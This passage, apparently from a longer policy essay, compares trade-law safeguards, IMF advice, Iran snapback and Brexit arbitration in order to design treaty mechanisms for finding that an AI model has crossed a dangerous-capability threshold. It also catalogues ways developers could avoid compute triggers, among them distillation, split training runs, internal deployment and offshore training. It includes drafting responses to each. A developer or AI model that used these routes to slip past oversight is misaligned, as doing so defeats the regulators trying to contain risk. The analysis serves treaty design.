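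The panel and the Appellate Body decided the legal questions themselves. India cited a rule that a developing country need not lift its restrictions if doing so would force it to change its development policy. The IMF had advised that India could manage its finances with ordinary economic tools, such as interest rates and the exchange rate. The Appellate Body accepted that advice, then decided as a matter of law that using such tools would not count as a change in development policy.

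India removed the last of the import restrictions by April 2001, but it had already offered to phase them out over several years, so the dispute was partly about timing. A state told to stop training its best model would give up far more by complying than India did.

The IMF had advantages that no AI body has. It regularly reviewed its members' finances, and they were obliged to give it data. It was also already familiar with India when the dispute began. METR, by contrast, depends on companies agreeing to let it in. A technical body that first asked for access after a dispute had started would be much easier to obstruct.

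Expertise also does not guarantee independence. Voting power in the IMF depends largely on economic size, and the United States, which brought the case against India, has the largest share, at about a sixth of the votes. That does not show that the United States influenced the IMF's answers, and the figures were not especially close. But neither China nor the United States is likely to accept the findings of an AI body in which the other has the most influence. The body would probably need a budget that neither country could cut off and senior staff whom neither could dismiss alone.

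### The textile committee

The WTO also tried a standing committee, the Textiles Monitoring Body (TMB). For decades, rich countries had used quotas to limit imports of textiles and clothing. A WTO agreement phased these out over ten years from 1995. During that time, an importing country could still restrict a product from a particular exporting country if imports were causing, or actually threatening, serious damage to its industry. The two governments had 60 days to agree. If they failed, the importing country could impose the restriction, but the TMB would review it and make recommendations within 30 days.

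The TMB had a chair and ten members. Governments appointed the members, who were nevertheless supposed to act in a personal capacity. They decided by consensus. To prevent governments from blocking decisions in their own disputes, the agreement did not require the consent of members appointed by the countries involved.

The United States strained this arrangement immediately. In 1995 it made more than twenty requests to restrict imports, and several exporting countries received requests over the same kinds of clothing. On Costa Rican underwear, the TMB found that the United States had not shown serious damage, but its members could not agree on whether there was an actual threat of it. The restriction stayed in place. Costa Rica took the dispute to a panel and later to the Appellate Body, and won.

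The TMB and a panel disagreed more sharply over wool shirts from India. The TMB accepted the American claim that the imports posed an actual threat, but the panel later found that the United States had not met the conditions for restricting them. The panel had more time and gave fuller reasons. The TMB may have understood the textile trade better, but it left much less of a record for others to check its judgement against.

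The TMB's recommendations were also easy to resist, because governments only had to "endeavour to accept" them. In 1999 the TMB recommended that the United States lift its restriction on Pakistani cotton yarn. The United States refused, and Pakistan had to begin the panel case that led to the ruling on later evidence. Pakistan won before the TMB, the panel and the Appellate Body, but the United States didn't lift the restriction until November 2001, after almost 32 of the maximum 36 months.

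American requests fell sharply after 1995. The prospect of review by the TMB may have helped, but the United States also lost its first two cases before panels, so the decline cannot be attributed to the TMB alone.

When the Textiles Monitoring Body could not reach a consensus, the country that had invoked the clause kept its restriction. In an AI treaty, deadlock would usually benefit a state that denied having crossed the threshold, because its duties would not begin without a finding. The treaty must therefore set both a deadline for the committee and the outcome if the deadline passes without agreement.

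The four arrangements have different weaknesses:

| Who decided | Speed | Expertise | Independence | What the loser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The party itself, under Article XXI | Immediate, but panel review took from two to almost five years | Full access to its own secrets | None before review | Ukraine accepted defeat, while the United States appealed and kept its measures |
| A national authority, with panel review | Often months, then years if challenged | Good access to domestic firms | Open to pressure at home, but outsiders can review its reasons | The United States withdrew its steel safeguards in 2003, after 21 months |
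| The IMF, advising a panel | About two years for the whole Indian case, including the appeal | Strong, with regular access to data | Separate from the parties, but with unequal votes | India removed its restrictions by 2001 |
| The TMB | 30 days for a first review | Specialist, but limited to the evidence before it | Appointed by governments | The United States refused to lift the yarn restriction |

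None of them both decided quickly and reliably got a powerful losing party to accept the decision. The IMF did best on expertise and acceptance, but it was advising on reserves that everyone already knew how to count, in a dispute that the United States had brought and won.

### What AI proposals say about deciding

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give the decision to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold and test any model above it during development. They would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If they determined that it did, states would have to make sure its development paused.

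This leaves the judgement to experts, but the proposal has no voting rule and no appeal, which would matter as soon as two institutes disagreed. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to carry out its most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the others would have to recognise its results. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the American and Chinese governments seem much less likely to accept each other's findings.

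China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote. They cite research that identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work, including Shanghai AI Laboratory. If China had named that laboratory as its institute, the laboratory's finding that no model had crossed the self-replication red line would have counted, and Fudan's contrary finding might not have. A state should have to choose its institute before there is a result to dispute, and other parties should be able to ask for a second test.

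The proposal requires both the United States and China to join but gives neither a formal veto. Each could still obstruct a finding through its own institute, or fail to enforce a pause, since states remain responsible for enforcement. International inspections would make it harder to obstruct a finding, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest they might also reduce suspicion.

Trager and co-authors propose an international organisation that would certify states, instead of individual models, against agreed standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A state could lose its certificate for supervising developers badly, even if nobody had settled exactly what a particular model could do. However, this is a slow way to respond to a single dangerous model, and certified states might be reluctant to restrict this trade with the United States or China if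 either was uncertified.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training compute, most of which would apply without a finding about what a model can do. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so the rules should apply before anyone has trained a model that has it.

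Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate verification, and the two countries would also check compliance independently. The council is small so that it can change the agreement quickly, and because these two governments have the most power over AI. Scher and colleagues expect other influential states might join the council later. The agreement also includes a dispute process, meant to avoid unnecessary "protective actions" against a suspected violator.

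If a council has two members with one vote each and decides by majority, either member can block any decision. That might be tolerable for changing the rules, since neither government would sign a treaty that the other could rewrite. It would be much worse for deciding whether one of them had broken the rules. The independent verification partly makes up for this, because each government could reach its own conclusion and act on it, but then there might be no common finding.

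The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that inspired the agreement, has another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This version creates an agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members are elected with regard to geographic balance. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection, which is prompted by suspicion that someone is breaking the rules.

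None of the five has a veto. The quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so the elected members could still meet and decide if all five stayed away. At least six members would have to stay away to prevent a meeting. Six members could also block the appointment of a new director-general if it required two-thirds of the whole council.

The agency's director-general can change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council votes if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. This is much faster than anything in the WTO, and it lets an expert act before politicians have agreed. But the council can dismiss the director-general by a two-thirds vote.

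The proposals differ mainly in how a government could stop a finding:

| Proposal | Who tests or verifies | Who votes | Route for challenging a decision | Can a great power block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | National safety institutes | No voting rule | None specified | Yes in practice, through its own institute or by not enforcing a pause |
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, plus American and Chinese verification | An Executive Council, initially the United States and China | A dispute process | Yes, if decisions require both |
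| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The agency's technical staff | A council of 15, mostly by majority | A dispute process | Not by its own vote, though it could refuse to comply |

Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), by Martin and Kelly, emphasises constraints that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Such audits would help under any of these voting rules, because a council member who rejected a finding would have to dispute a published record. But the parties would still need to decide whose interpretation of an audit is binding.

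A finding may have no effect even if no country can veto it. The United States had no veto over the panels of December 2022, and it kept its measures anyway. A better compromise may be to let the great powers block changes to the threshold but not findings that a model has crossed it. They could protect their interests while the parties were still choosing the rules, before anyone knew whose model would be affected first. WTO members similarly settled the $1,000 income test before India crossed it.

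### Separating the finding from the consequence

The Indian case suggests a division of labour. Technical experts could establish whether a test was run properly and what the model did, and a political or legal body could then decide which duties followed and whether a pause was fair to the host country.

This would have made the disagreement between Fudan and Shanghai AI Laboratory easier to resolve. A technical body could have reported how often each model copied itself, and with what instructions and tools. Whether that was enough to fire the trigger would then have depended on the treaty's definition.

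Technical findings can include judgements as well as measurements. The IMF reported that India had $25.1 billion in reserves and judged that it needed $16 billion, which left the panel little to decide on that point. An AI body might similarly report that a model improved novices' success rate by 14 percentage points and judge whether the evidence was strong enough to put the model over a 10-point threshold. It should probably do both, because if the council made the second judgement, a government could accept every number in the report and still insist that the result was inconclusive.

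The body should be more careful about declaring a model safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" of safety, so a finding that a model did not cross one threshold should not release its developer from its other duties.

Separating the two decisions also gives governments another chance to block the result. A test can achieve little by itself. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for American law, for example, a government evaluator would test models but could not stop their release (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A developer could go ahead if the deadline passed before testing was finished, so a slow evaluator would have the same effect as a favourable result.

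A technical finding could instead take effect unless the council voted to reject it. Suppose a technical body correctly flags 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If the council must approve each finding, and disagreement leads it to approve only 60 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones, the duty will cover 54 percent of dangerous models and 3 percent of harmless ones. If findings stand unless the council rejects them, and it rejects 10 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones, the duty will cover 81 percent of dangerous models and 6 percent of harmless ones. In this example, putting the burden on those who want to reject a finding raises coverage of dangerous models by 27 percentage points and coverage of harmless ones by only 3.

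States might accept this for a duty to secure a model's weights, but they would probably insist on a positive vote before a long halt to training. A treaty could make security measures and a short pause automatic after the finding, but require the council's approval to extend the pause.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member's request for a challenge inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. This makes it very difficult for an accused state to block an inspection with the help of a few allies. But no member has ever requested one, perhaps because governments fear retaliation or worry about revealing how they learned of a violation. An AI treaty should therefore let the technical body begin an investigation itself, so that no government has to make the accusation.

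## What happens between the finding and the obligation

Even after a technical body finds that a model is over the threshold, the host state may have no duty yet. A political leader may be free to ignore the finding, or a legal challenge may delay the duty for years. Drafters have to decide whether the response follows automatically, what applies while a state disputes the finding, and how long the response lasts.

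### Findings that a president could disregard

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted a special safeguard that other members could use against Chinese goods alone until December 2013. A government had to find "market disruption", meaning that rapidly increasing imports were a significant cause of material injury. This test was easier to meet than the one for an ordinary safeguard, which requires serious injury and unforeseen developments.

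The United States put this safeguard into domestic law as Section 421 of its Trade Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Tire Imports*, the ITC generally had 60 days to decide whether there was market disruption. If it found disruption, the US Trade Representative sought a settlement with China and recommended a response to the president, who made the final decision. The whole process was supposed to take no more than 150 days.

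After a finding of disruption, the president had to restrict imports unless doing so would seriously harm national security or have an adverse effect on the American economy "clearly greater than the benefits". Before 2009 the ITC found disruption in four of six cases, those concerning pedestal actuators, wire hangers, waterworks fittings and steel pipe. President George W. Bush refused to restrict imports in all four, on economic grounds. A company in the actuator industry sued, and a federal appeals court held that judges could not review the president's decision.

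Bush may well have been right about the economics, since tariffs raise prices for everyone who buys hangers or pipe. The same exception would do much more damage in an AI treaty. A government could nearly always argue that restricting its leading model would cost its own economy more than it gained, because much of the danger would fall on other countries.

In April 2009 a union representing tyre workers filed a petition about Chinese tyres. The ITC found by four votes to two that the imports were disrupting the market, and recommended an extra tariff of 55 percent in the first year. President Obama announced, 144 days after the petition, an extra tariff of 35 percent that would fall to 25 percent by the third year. China challenged the tariffs at the WTO and lost before both the panel and the Appellate Body. Governments that defended ordinary safeguards in this period lost every case that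 reached a ruling, so the looser wording probably helped.

One president refused to act four times and another, Obama, acted once, which is too little evidence to separate the effect of the law from the two presidents' politics. Still, Obama's choice of a lower tariff suggests a safer kind of discretion. An AI treaty could let a leader choose among obligations of different strength but require the leader to choose one.

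### What applies during a dispute

China began its case against the tyre tariffs in September 2009, and WTO members adopted the final ruling in October 2011, almost 25 months later. The tariffs were due to last 36 months, so if China had won, the ruling would have come about two-thirds of the way through. The target under WTO rules is no more than 12 months from the creation of a panel to the adoption of a ruling after an appeal, but that stage took about 21 months in this case.

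A government that loses a safeguard case generally has to end the measure but does not have to repay the tariffs it collected. Because the case takes so long, the government can gain from an unlawful safeguard.

Delay can also hurt the importing country, if its producers fail while officials are still investigating. Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, a government may impose a provisional safeguard when waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair, but it first needs a preliminary finding of "clear evidence" that imports have caused or threaten serious injury. The measure can last at most 200 days, which count towards the safeguard's overall time limit. It should be a tariff, and the government must promptly refund it if the full investigation finds no injury.

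Most of this would suit an AI treaty. Officials could act on preliminary evidence, but only for a short time and only where the harm might be irreversible. The refund is harder to copy, because a company that had to stop training a harmless model can't get back six months of lost development the way an importer gets back its money. Compensation might cover the company's expenses, but it probably wouldn't make up for the customers it lost to a rival.

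### Appeals that nobody can hear

WTO members adopt a panel's ruling unless every member, including the winner, objects. An appeal postpones adoption until the Appellate Body has finished, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear one. A losing government can therefore suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing, as India did in the export-subsidy case.

The United States has done this too, while blocking the appointments that would let the appeals proceed. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled against American tax credits that rewarded the use of domestic content, and the United States appealed. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) treats the case as evidence of a wider crisis in WTO reform. On 24 February the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 members to fill the vacancies (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps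 non-functional*). By late June it had blocked the proposal 98 times (Kanth, 2026, *Trade*).

Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body. Under this agreement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), arbitrators are supposed to rule within 90 days. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a ministerial statement from March, came from 34 participants, including the European Union, China, Japan and the United Kingdom. *Some MPIA Updates* (2025) notes that the arbitrators have already decided an appeal over China's enforcement of intellectual property rights.

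The MPIA works only between governments that have joined it, and the United States has not. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to stay inoperative for years and hope the MPIA will eventually cover every WTO member.

An AI treaty should not give any state this way out. An appeal should not suspend the duty to secure a model's weights. If the parties fail to appoint a judge by a set date, someone outside their control, such as the head of an existing international court, should appoint one.

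### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN sanctions and set out a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring them.

Normally, any of the Council's five permanent members could have vetoed a proposal to restore the sanctions. The drafters avoided this by reversing the question, as Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, explain. The procedure has four steps:

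1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If none has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notice.
4. If it does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.

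A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution to continue the relief, but no member can use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. They also return if the resolution gets fewer than the nine votes it needs.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 but tried to use snapback on 20 August 2020. Every member of the fifteen-seat Council except the United States and the Dominican Republic objected that the United States had given up that right by leaving, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Indonesia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, declined to take the matter further because the members disagreed. Niger did the same when it took over in September, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020).

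The United States had a serious legal argument, which the UN Security Council (2020) circulated as an official document. Resolution 2231 named the country as a participant, and US officials argued that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change a binding resolution. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but nearly every other government acted as though they had not.

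Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice themselves on 28 August 2025, saying that Iran had exceeded the limits on its nuclear programme and restricted inspections. This time South Korea, as president, put forward the required resolution. On 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

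Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan cast the four votes in favour. Russia argued that the Europeans had no legal grounds for snapback and had themselves violated the deal. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, and Iran denied any breach. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also won only four votes, as Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported. The sanctions returned the next day.

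The two attempts suggest that the strength of an automatic clause depends on the rule for who can trigger it. In 2020 the Council never voted on Iran's conduct because most members thought the countdown had not started. An AI treaty could avoid that argument by letting a technical body's finding start the countdown. It should also state whether a party that has withdrawn can still request a finding.

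### What snapback did not restore

Sievers and Daws noticed in January 2020 that the resolution did not explicitly provide for the committee and the panel of experts that had overseen the old sanctions, but they presumed that both would return. Both were formally restored, but the Council appoints the experts by consensus and never agreed on any. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

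Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) notes that the sanctions remain in force, but Russia calls their return illegal. Russia also maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France has said it will study ways to ensure that states enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one Western governments and others set up after Russia ended the UN's expert monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

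Restoring the sanctions did not restore inspections either. UN inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Iran moved to suspend a new agreement with the inspectors after the sanctions returned. Inspectors had already lost much of their access by then, so the return of sanctions was at most one cause of the problem.

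If an AI obligation takes effect automatically, the means of monitoring it should too. Inspectors should be appointed, funded and authorized to enter facilities before anyone makes a finding, because a state that opposes the finding may refuse to approve these arrangements later.

Copying snapback would also be politically harder than the Iranian case suggests. Russia and China accepted the reversed veto for sanctions on Iran, but the United States and China would have to accept it for obligations on their own companies.

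### How threats and haste affect a clause

Article 16 of the Northern Ireland Protocol, part of the 2019 Brexit withdrawal agreement, allowed each side to act before anyone checked its reasons. The Protocol kept Northern Ireland under EU customs and product rules to avoid checks at the Irish border. Under Article 16, either side could suspend parts of it if the Protocol led to "serious economic, societal or environmental difficulties" that were likely to persist, or to diversion of trade. Melo Araujo (2022), in *A Contextual Analysis of Article 16 of the Ireland–Northern Ireland Protocol*, points out that the difficulties did not have to be unforeseen and that the clause set no minimum amount of diverted trade.

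In January 2021, when the EU was short of COVID-19 vaccines, the European Commission drafted export controls that would have used Article 16 to cover shipments to Northern Ireland. The draft leaked and caused an uproar, because the controls would have led to the border checks that the Protocol was meant to prevent. The Commission quickly dropped the plan to use Article 16. Its legal case was also weak, since the Protocol had not caused the vaccine shortage.

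The political damage outlasted the reversal because British opponents of the Protocol now had a precedent, and they pressed their government to use the clause. In July 2021 the government said that the conditions had been met. It had not used the clause by the time the two sides revised the arrangements in 2023, but the threat remained during their negotiations. The EU reportedly considered suspending the wider trade agreement in response.

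The Protocol did place some limits on using the clause. A party normally had to consult for a month before acting, though it could skip this in exceptional circumstances. The two sides had to review any measure every three months, and the other side could take "rebalancing measures" of its own. But an arbitration panel had up to 12 months to rule on whether a party had used the clause lawfully.

Melo Araujo contrasts this with the economic safeguards in EU accession treaties. New members could not act until the Commission confirmed that the conditions were met. They used those safeguards repeatedly, with little controversy.

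An AI treaty could have a similar gatekeeper for emergencies. Before a state demanded a halt to a rival's model, the technical body could take three days to privately check whether the evidence supported the demand. This would not stop states from making public threats, but a threat the body had declined to support should carry less weight.

### Arbitration in thirty days

The EU and the United Kingdom gave themselves a faster procedure in their Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has applied since 2021. If one side weakens its labour, environmental or subsidy rules so far that trade between them suffers materially, the other may take rebalancing measures under Article 411, such as a tariff. These measures must be proportionate and based on reliable evidence.

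The two sides first have 14 days to consult. If they find no solution, the complaining side may act five days later, unless the other side asks for arbitration within those five days. The tribunal then has 30 days from its creation to rule. If it misses that deadline, the complaining side may act after another three days, and the other side may take proportionate countermeasures until the ruling arrives.

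This is a sensible way to deal with a slow tribunal. The complaining side does not have to wait indefinitely, but it risks countermeasures if it acts without a ruling. But thirty days is a very short time to judge a policy's effects on trade, and a tribunal might meet that deadline only by relying heavily on evidence the complaining side had prepared.

An AI tribunal could work to a similar timetable if it had the test records on its first day and reviewed the technical finding instead of repeating the tests. The countermeasures would also need to change, because a state that objected to an AI duty should not be able to respond by relaxing the security of its other models.

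### Comparing disputes with model releases

Even a fairly quick trade dispute is slow compared with AI development. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to the stronger Mythos Preview in April. The table assumes that the length of the tasks models can complete keeps doubling every 89 days, as METR estimated, and that a developer has a stronger model every three months.

| Procedure | Time | Stronger models in that time | Growth in task length |
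|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback | 30 days | 0 | 1.3 times |
| EU–UK rebalancing, with arbitration | 49 days, plus time to appoint the tribunal | 0 | 1.5 times |
| Section 421, from petition to tariff | 150 days | 1 | 3.2 times |
| Longest provisional safeguard | 200 days | 2 | 4.7 times |
| Arbitration over Article 16 | Up to 12 months | 4 | 17 times |
| The tyre dispute | Almost 25 months | 8 | About 350 times |

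The trend might well slow over two years, so the last figure is not a forecast. Even if doubling took twice as long, the growth would still be about 19-fold. By the time a tribunal ruled on a model, the developer might have stopped using it.

A finding should therefore also cover the developer's later models until tests show that they lack the capability. Otherwise the developer could dispute each finding until it had replaced the model, and then do the same with the next one.

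### The cost of acting too soon or too late

While a dispute continues, the treaty could leave the developer free of interim duties, impose graded duties, or require a temporary pause. Graded duties might require the developer to secure the weights, limit access to approved users and keep full records, while letting research continue. A pause would also halt deployment and further training.

As an illustration, suppose that a dangerous model with no interim duty would cause an expected harm of 100 during the dispute. Graded duties would cost the developer 2 and prevent 70 percent of the harm. A pause would cost 10 and prevent only 90 percent, because somebody could still steal the weights.

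| Interim rule | Cost if the finding is a false alarm | Cost if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0 | 100 |
| Graded duties | 2 | 32 |
| Temporary pause | 10 | 20 |

If *q* is the chance that the finding is right, the average loss is 100*q* with no duty, 2 + 30*q* with graded duties, and 10 + 10*q* with a pause. The loss is lowest with no duty when *q* is below about 3 percent, with graded duties from there up to 40 percent, and with a pause above that.

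The answer depends heavily on how much harm people expect. If the harm is 1,000, a pause becomes the best choice once *q* passes 4 percent. If it is 20, a pause is never the best choice, and graded duties are worthwhile only above about 14 percent. Governments that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about the interim rule even if they accept the same test results. They may find it easier to agree on graded duties, which are the best choice over a wide range of assumptions and impose little burden when the alarm is false.

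A second test can help decide whether to move from graded duties to a pause. Suppose a preliminary finding has a 30 percent chance of being right and the harm is the original 100. Graded duties should begin at once. A second team, which confirms 90 percent of correct findings and 10 percent of false ones, then tests the model. If the team confirms the finding, the chance that it is right rises to about 79 percent, which justifies a pause. If the team does not, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent, which is still just enough to keep the graded duties until the final ruling.

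The interim rule also affects who benefits from a long dispute. With no interim duty, a developer gains from every month of delay, much as a government gains by keeping an unlawful safeguard in place. If the developer must pause until the dispute is settled, it wants a quick answer and has good reason to give inspectors what they need. Its rivals would then benefit from delay, so they should have no power to prolong the case.

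If the tribunal misses its deadline, the pause could lapse while the graded duties continue. A developer with a harmless model could then resume work, while a developer with a dangerous one would still have to protect it.

### When the duty should end

If an ordinary safeguard is due to last more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals. To extend it past the first four years, the government must find that it is still necessary and that the domestic industry is adjusting. These rules assume that the industry will recover or shrink, after which the safeguard has no purpose.

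The restored UN sanctions on Iran have no end date. Lifting them would take a new Council resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. But the power to restore them, known as snapback, was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to use it before then or lose it. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, dealt with its uranium stockpile and resumed talks, but the two sides could not agree on terms. The deadline may have forced a decision that both would have preferred to put off.

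An industry can recover over time, but a dangerous AI model's weights are as useful to a thief in the fourth year as in the first, unless equally capable models have become public or defences against them have improved. The duty to secure the weights should therefore have no fixed end date, though a developer could ask to end it by showing that theft would no longer add much danger.

A pause needs a fixed end date because the losses it causes grow every month. The treaty could allow an extension only if the technical body shows that specific safeguards are still missing and that the developer could realistically build them in the extra time. If nobody knows how to make the model safe, the parties should vote openly on whether to ban it rather than obscure that decision with a series of short extensions.

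## Changing the threshold and closing the ways around it

A developer facing a long pause may be able to rearrange its work so that the trigger never fires, without hiding its model or contesting the finding. This avoidance breaks no rule, so better detection and larger penalties do nothing to deter it. If avoiding a duty costs less than complying with it, the developer will avoid it even when inspectors can see everything it does. The parties can respond by rewriting the clause, but the power to rewrite it also lets them raise the threshold for a company that is about to cross it.

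### Protection without a safeguard

In 1980 Ford and the United Auto Workers asked the US government for a safeguard against imported cars. The ITC refused by three votes to two, because it thought the recession had hurt carmakers more than imports had. The following spring, under heavy American pressure, Japan announced that it would ship no more than 1.68 million cars to the United States over the next year.

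This was a voluntary export restraint. Because the limit was formally Japan's own choice, the United States did not have to prove injury, compensate anyone or restrict cars from other countries. Japanese carmakers could charge more for each car, which made the limit easier for the Japanese government to accept. The limit applied to the number of cars rather than their value, so the carmakers also shipped larger and more expensive models. The restraint lasted in some form until 1994.

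When the Agreement on Safeguards banned such arrangements, it gave governments four years to end most existing ones. But governments could still use anti-dumping duties. WTO members adopted roughly 3,000 anti-dumping measures between 1995 and 2014, compared with the 147 safeguards that Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Lester counted over almost the same period. The ratio of about 20 to 1 overstates the difference, since an anti-dumping measure covers a product from one country and a safeguard normally covers it from all countries. Even so, governments had clear reasons to prefer anti-dumping duties. They have to show only "material" injury, which is a lower standard than the one for safeguards, and they can single out one country. They can also renew the duty every five years if they find that dumping and injury would otherwise return.

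Export restraints have also come back. In 2018 South Korea avoided the new American steel tariff by accepting a quota of 70 percent of its average shipments from 2015 to 2017.

Tightening one clause does not reduce the demand for protection, so governments move to the least burdensome option that remains. Suppose the burden on a government is 20 for a safeguard, 12 for an anti-dumping duty and 8 for a negotiated restraint. Banning the restraint raises the minimum burden of protection from 8 to 12. Doubling the burden of a safeguard would change nothing, because governments already had less burdensome options. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore worry most about the least burdensome way around its obligations that they have left open.

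### Altered and rerouted goods

Exporters avoid duties too. An American anti-dumping order on Mexican steel wire rod covered diameters from 5 millimetres to just under 19. The producer Deacero began selling 4.75-millimetre rod. In 2012 the Commerce Department called this a minor alteration and extended the duty to it. A trade court disagreed, partly because thinner rod already existed when the department wrote the order. In 2016 an appeals court sided with the department.

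This case is hard because exporters cannot rely on a number that officials can stretch, but any exporter can work out how to avoid the duty if the number is fixed.

American law also lets officials extend a duty to products that firms develop later and to goods they finish in another country. The European Union can extend a duty to goods assembled abroad if at least 60 percent of the value of their parts comes from the country under the duty, unless assembly adds more than 25 percent of the manufacturing cost. Exporters can presumably avoid the duty by keeping the share of parts from that country just below 60 percent.

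Rules against rerouting trade tend to lag behind the firms that do it. In August 2023 the Commerce Department found that five companies were finishing Chinese solar products in Southeast Asia to avoid American duties. President Biden had already suspended the resulting duties until June 2024. The United States imposed new duties on solar products from four Southeast Asian countries in 2025, but production had begun moving to Laos and Indonesia. That July, American manufacturers asked for duties on imports from Laos, Indonesia and India.

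WTO members have no common rule on circumvention. Negotiators could not agree on one in 1994 and passed the question to a committee, which has never settled it. An AI treaty would need a common rule, because otherwise a government that wanted to help its developers could write a lenient one.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, argues that AI firms will find it harder to avoid the rules than exporters did. About two dozen organisations work at the frontier in the United States and China, whereas some 50,000 exporters had to be persuaded to obey the trade controls. It adds that if engineers from both countries agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, "no firm can transship its way around the specification". The small number of firms is an advantage, since inspectors can know them all by name, but a common test binds only the models that developers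 submit to it.

### Routes around an AI trigger

Developers have already done most of what avoidance would require, usually for ordinary engineering reasons.

Developers can get around a threshold by splitting a training run or renaming the resulting model. DeepSeek made its R1 model, released in January 2025, by training its earlier V3 model further. It later put the cost of that further training at about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3's main run. A treaty that counted only the further training would miss about 95 percent of the combined spending.

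Distillation can give a smaller model much of a larger model's ability with very little compute. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 answers, most written with R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics exam, close to R1's 79.8 percent. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead scored only 47 percent.

If those answers averaged 5,000 tokens each, training on them once would take 6 × 32 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens, or about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than a tenth of the 10²² operations above which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Counting the operations R1 needed to write the answers, as the EU does for synthetic data, would add only about 3 × 10²⁰. Almost all the relevant compute went into training R1.

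Another option is to add compute when people use the model. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford University trained a 32-billion-parameter model called s1 in 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. By making the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped, the team raised its score on the same exam from 50 to 57 percent. The exam had 30 questions, so the gain was two more correct answers. OpenAI's o3 is stronger evidence. In December 2024 its score on a set of visual puzzles rose from 76 to 88 percent when it used about 170 times as much compute.

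A company can also keep its best model internal, as Anthropic did with "Model 2". The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the market, and it may not cover purely internal use.

Finally, developers can move the work abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data, and that their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. American export controls made such chips hard to buy in China but did not stop the company from renting them elsewhere. If Malaysia were outside an AI treaty and the duty applied only to training on a party's territory, a developer could avoid the duty in the same way.

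Each route needs its own response:

| Route | Drafting response | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting or renaming a run | Count a model family together, adding up all the training behind the latest version | Earlier training that the developer leaves out of its records |
| Distillation | Add the training compute of the model that supplied the answers | Copying from a rival's model through ordinary customer accounts |
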